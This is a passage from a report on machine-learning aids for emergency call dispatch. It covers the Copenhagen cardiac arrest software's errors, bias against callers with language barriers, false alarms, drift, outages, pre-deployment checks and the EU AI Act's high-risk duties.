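Weaker skills would also make some aids worse. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* describes a Copenhagen model that bases its advice entirely on the conversation between caller and call-taker. The paper therefore presents the model as a support for skilled questioning, not a replacement. If call-takers stopped asking about a drooping face because they expected the model to detect strokes, the model would have less information for detecting them.

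Regular practice without the aid is the obvious safeguard, but it has to exercise the right skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots still handled the controls well, but many had trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. By analogy, dispatchers would need more practice at questioning callers and weighing their answers than at entering codes. In the simulated chemical plant, AI advice helped with the two easier faults but not the hardest, so drills should include difficult cases.

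### Callers whom an aid serves badly

An aid can perform well on average and poorly for some callers. Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *When the machine is wrong*, examined the errors of the Copenhagen cardiac arrest software in 169,236 calls. It had detected 84.5% of arrests. Trained auditors listened to the calls it got wrong and recorded what had happened in them:

| Feature of the call | Share |
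|---|---|
| **Arrests the software missed** | |
| Caller described a completely different condition | 31% |
| Caller said the patient was breathing normally | 28% |
| Language barrier | 23% |
| **Alerts with no confirmed arrest** | |
| Caller said the patient was unconscious | 28% |
| Patient was dead, with irreversible signs of death | 13% |

The published rates imply about 180 missed arrests, of which roughly 42 involved a language barrier. These figures alone do not show that the software was worse for those callers, because the share of detected arrests that involved a language barrier is also needed. If that share was 10%, the software detected about 70% of arrests with a language barrier and 86% of the rest. If it was 23%, the software did equally well for both groups. Lee and colleagues rate the analysis as at high risk of bias.

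Human call handlers have similar difficulties. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* covers 184 arrests among patients whom an English ambulance service took to one hospital. Call handlers recognised 72.8% of them. The odds of recognition were much lower when the patient was reported to be breathing (odds ratio 0.29). For example, if handlers recognised 80% of arrests without such a report, they would recognise about 54% with one. *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA recognition ScR 2024 data tables* (2024), from the international resuscitation committee ILCOR, summarises a study in which recognition and chest compressions also came later in calls with a language barrier.

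An aid trained on such calls may therefore preserve an existing disadvantage. In principle, it could also reduce that disadvantage, for example by prompting the operator to bring in an interpreter or ask the caller to describe each breath. Danish researchers are reviewing emergency calls about cardiac arrests in social housing areas around Copenhagen, where survival appears particularly low. They want to know whether language barriers or different descriptions of symptoms delay recognition, according to ScienceNews' *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*.

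Some developers check how well their models work for different groups. The Copenhagen stroke model recognised strokes better than call-takers in both sexes and across age groups. But a caller's fluency or accent is usually harder to find in a record than age or sex. Lee and colleagues found that dispatch studies reported demographic characteristics and language coverage incompletely.

### False alarms and flawed targets

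Only 17.8% of the Copenhagen alerts were correct. If correct and false alerts came in random order, any ten in a row would have a 14% chance of all being false (0.822¹⁰). A dispatcher who had just seen ten false alerts could reasonably pay less attention to the next one. This may have happened in the trial, but Blomberg and colleagues did not report whether dispatchers responded less to alerts after a run of false ones.

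Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real cases. Removing alerts about patients who are clearly beyond help would avoid those extra misses, but it may achieve little. Based on the 2023 figures, eliminating all such alerts would raise the share of correct alerts only from about 17% to 19%. Lee and colleagues recommend that each service decide what balance of misses and false alarms it can accept for each task.

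A flaw in what an aid is trained to predict is harder to notice, because the aid can still score well. A police priority model, for example, might learn from the codes that officers enter at the scene. Gillooly's Michigan study found that those codes partly reflect the call-taker's original choice. A model trained on them would learn some of the call-takers' habits and then appear accurate when tested against similar records.

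Ambulance records can mislead a model when successful treatment makes a dangerous condition look mild. Suppose an aid correctly gives high priority to patients with severe allergic reactions, and crews treat them before they deteriorate. The records would then show many of these patients in fair condition, and a new version of the aid trained on those records could lower their priority. To prevent this, developers need to record the patient's condition when the crew arrived and the treatment the crew gave, as well as how the case ended.

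### When calls change

An aid can become less accurate even if its code does not change, a problem engineers call drift. This can happen when callers adopt new words, a centre changes its questions, or a new telephone line brings in different patients.

The share of alerts that are false is especially sensitive to the mix of calls. About 66 of every 10,000 calls the Copenhagen software analysed concerned a cardiac arrest. If the centre merged with an advice line and that figure fell to 33, the share of alerts that were correct would fall from 18% to about 10%, even if the software still detected 85% of arrests and wrongly flagged 2.6% of other calls.

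Early results from Copenhagen suggest that software can still detect cardiac arrests reliably several years after it was trained. The developers trained theirs on calls from 2014. It detected 84.1% of arrests in their first test on recordings and 85.0% in live use in 2018 and 2019, and it ruled out other calls equally well both times. Other models may not last as well, because people describe a cardiac arrest in much the same way from year to year. A model that relies on local dispatch codes, as many priority models do, could fail as soon as the codes change. The Copenhagen results also end before the pandemic, which changed the illnesses people called about and the words they used.

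Random variation limits how quickly a centre can notice drift. Copenhagen's software analysed about 69 cardiac arrests a month. At that volume, a true detection rate of 85% would vary by about 4 percentage points from month to month, so a fall to 80% could easily go unnoticed for several months. Over a year, the random variation shrinks to just over 1 point. If callers with a language barrier account for a tenth of arrests, the detection rate for that group would still vary by about 4 points over a full year. Small centres would need to combine their figures to monitor such a group at all.

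Lee and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, periodic recalibration and a record of each version in use. MADLAD checked whether dispatchers' compliance with the score changed over time. A centre needs to monitor both the model's performance and staff compliance, because staff can lose trust in a stable model, making it less useful, or keep following one that has deteriorated.

### When the aid fails

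The Copenhagen software was down for about a quarter of the calls during the trial. It detected 85% of the cardiac arrests in the calls it analysed. If the calls it did not analyse contained arrests at the same rate, it flagged about 64% of all arrests (0.85 × 0.747), fewer than the dispatchers recognised.

The outages were spread evenly over the day and over dispatchers, so they did not bias the trial. In routine use, however, they pose a problem because dispatchers could not tell whether the software was running unless an alert appeared. The chance of a cardiac arrest was about 1 in 1,000 on calls that the software analysed without raising an alert, and about 1 in 150 on calls that it never analysed. A dispatcher who took the lack of an alert as reassurance would therefore be wrong about six times as often during an outage.

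A visible status light would remove that confusion cheaply. Lee and colleagues also recommend agreed fallback procedures for interruptions, incomplete audio and low-confidence predictions, but they cite no dispatch study that tested such procedures. If a motorway control room's optimiser fails partway through an incident, the operator's next decision may depend on a plan that is no longer on the screen. Printing or saving each approved plan would help.

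### Checks before and during use

Researchers have used several of these safeguards as part of a study, but that does not show that they prevent harm in routine work.

| Check | What dispatch researchers have done | What remains a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Run the aid silently first | Both randomised trials recorded advice that dispatchers could not see | A silent period in every new centre |
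| Measure agreement and accuracy together | Both trials measured accuracy, but neither measured agreement | Measuring the two on the same calls |
| Log overrides | Both trials recorded whether dispatchers followed the advice | Regular review of the logs |
| Monitor by caller group | Auditors examined the Copenhagen errors once | Continuous monitoring |
| Practise without the aid | Neither trial tested this | Regular unaided drills |

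A silent run shows how the aid performs on a centre's own calls before its output can influence anyone. To estimate a detection rate of about 85% to within 5 percentage points, a centre needs about 200 true cases. Copenhagen would record that many cardiac arrests in three months, while a centre with ten a month would need almost two years. Since developers have seldom tested dispatch models on data from elsewhere, a buyer cannot assume the published accuracy will hold at its own centre.

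A silent run cannot show how operators will respond to the advice. The Copenhagen software was more sensitive than dispatchers in live use, but showing them its alerts made no significant difference. After the silent period, a centre can test the response by showing the advice on a random half of calls, as both trials did. If it then permanently withheld advice on a small random share of calls, it would also have records that the aid had not influenced, which help to detect drift and train later versions. Withholding advice becomes harder to justify once there is good evidence that the advice saves lives.

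Centres need to measure agreement and accuracy on the same recorded calls, with and without the aid. The test should include plenty of calls on which the aid is wrong, because if an aid is right 90% of the time, a random set of 30 calls contains only about three of its mistakes, too few to show whether operators catch them. A centre could choose 20 calls with correct advice and 10 with wrong advice, report the results separately, and then weight them by how common each kind of call is in practice. If agreement rises on both sets but accuracy falls on the calls with wrong advice, operators are following the aid's mistakes.

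An override log is most useful if it records the operator's provisional decision, the advice, the final decision, the reason for any difference and the version of the software. Blomberg and colleagues logged both the alerts that dispatchers heeded and those they ignored, so they could calculate that dispatchers who saw the alerts would have recognised 22 more arrests if they had followed every one. But an override log contains no entry for a patient whom both the operator and the aid missed. Matching calls to a national register of cardiac arrests revealed those cases in Copenhagen. Motorway centres could similarly match their records to police crash reports.

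### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, classes some uses as high-risk, including systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances or set priorities for dispatching them, and safety components in road traffic management. The Act allows these uses but sets conditions for them.

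Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. One high-risk example, which closely resembles the Copenhagen software, is a tool that listens to a call, compares it with past calls and helps the call-taker judge its severity. A tool that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, but if its transcript feeds a second program that rates urgency, the two count as one high-risk system.

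For road traffic, the rule covers only operators that a member state has officially identified as critical. The draft guidelines include software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, and real-time translation between a control centre and drivers. They exclude software that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change. An aid that recommends a lane closure to a motorway operator falls between these examples. A July 2026 amendment further complicates its status by treating systems as safety components if their failure would endanger people, but not if they are used solely for efficiency or convenience. The Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

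The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the dates on which the high-risk duties apply:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| New systems for emergency calls, dispatch or critical road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are high-risk because they are, or belong to, regulated products such as certain medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

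An older system must comply if its design changes significantly after the duties start to apply. Without such a change, only older systems intended for public authorities have to comply. A public ambulance service that already uses a call-listening aid could have until August 2030, but a major redesign of the aid in 2028 would bring the duties forward.

Developers of a high-risk system will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, document the system, build in automatic logs, and test its accuracy and robustness. They must also design it so that people can oversee it, and the Act mentions the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Organisations that use the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it, although road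 traffic systems are exempt.

These duties match several of the checks above, especially logging and monitoring. The Act does not require a centre to measure whether its operators agree with one another, or to have them practise without the aid. It also generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. This would leave out many scripted dispatch protocols, although they can cause shared errors just as learned models can.

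The amendment makes it easier to check high-risk systems for harmful bias. Developers and users of these systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct such bias. They must first establish that other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. An ambulance service could use such data to check whether a decision aid misses more emergencies among some ethnic groups, but the amendment does not require it to do so.

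### Aviation and the United States

In European aviation, the AI Act applies mainly through existing safety law. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The 2026 amendment extended this duty to more parts of the main aviation regulation from July 2026. An air traffic control aid will therefore have to meet these aviation rules, which can differ in detail from those for an ambulance dispatch aid.

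In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and train the people who oversee it (memorandum M-25-21). The memorandum applies to the FAA, but not to the counties and cities that run most 911 centres.
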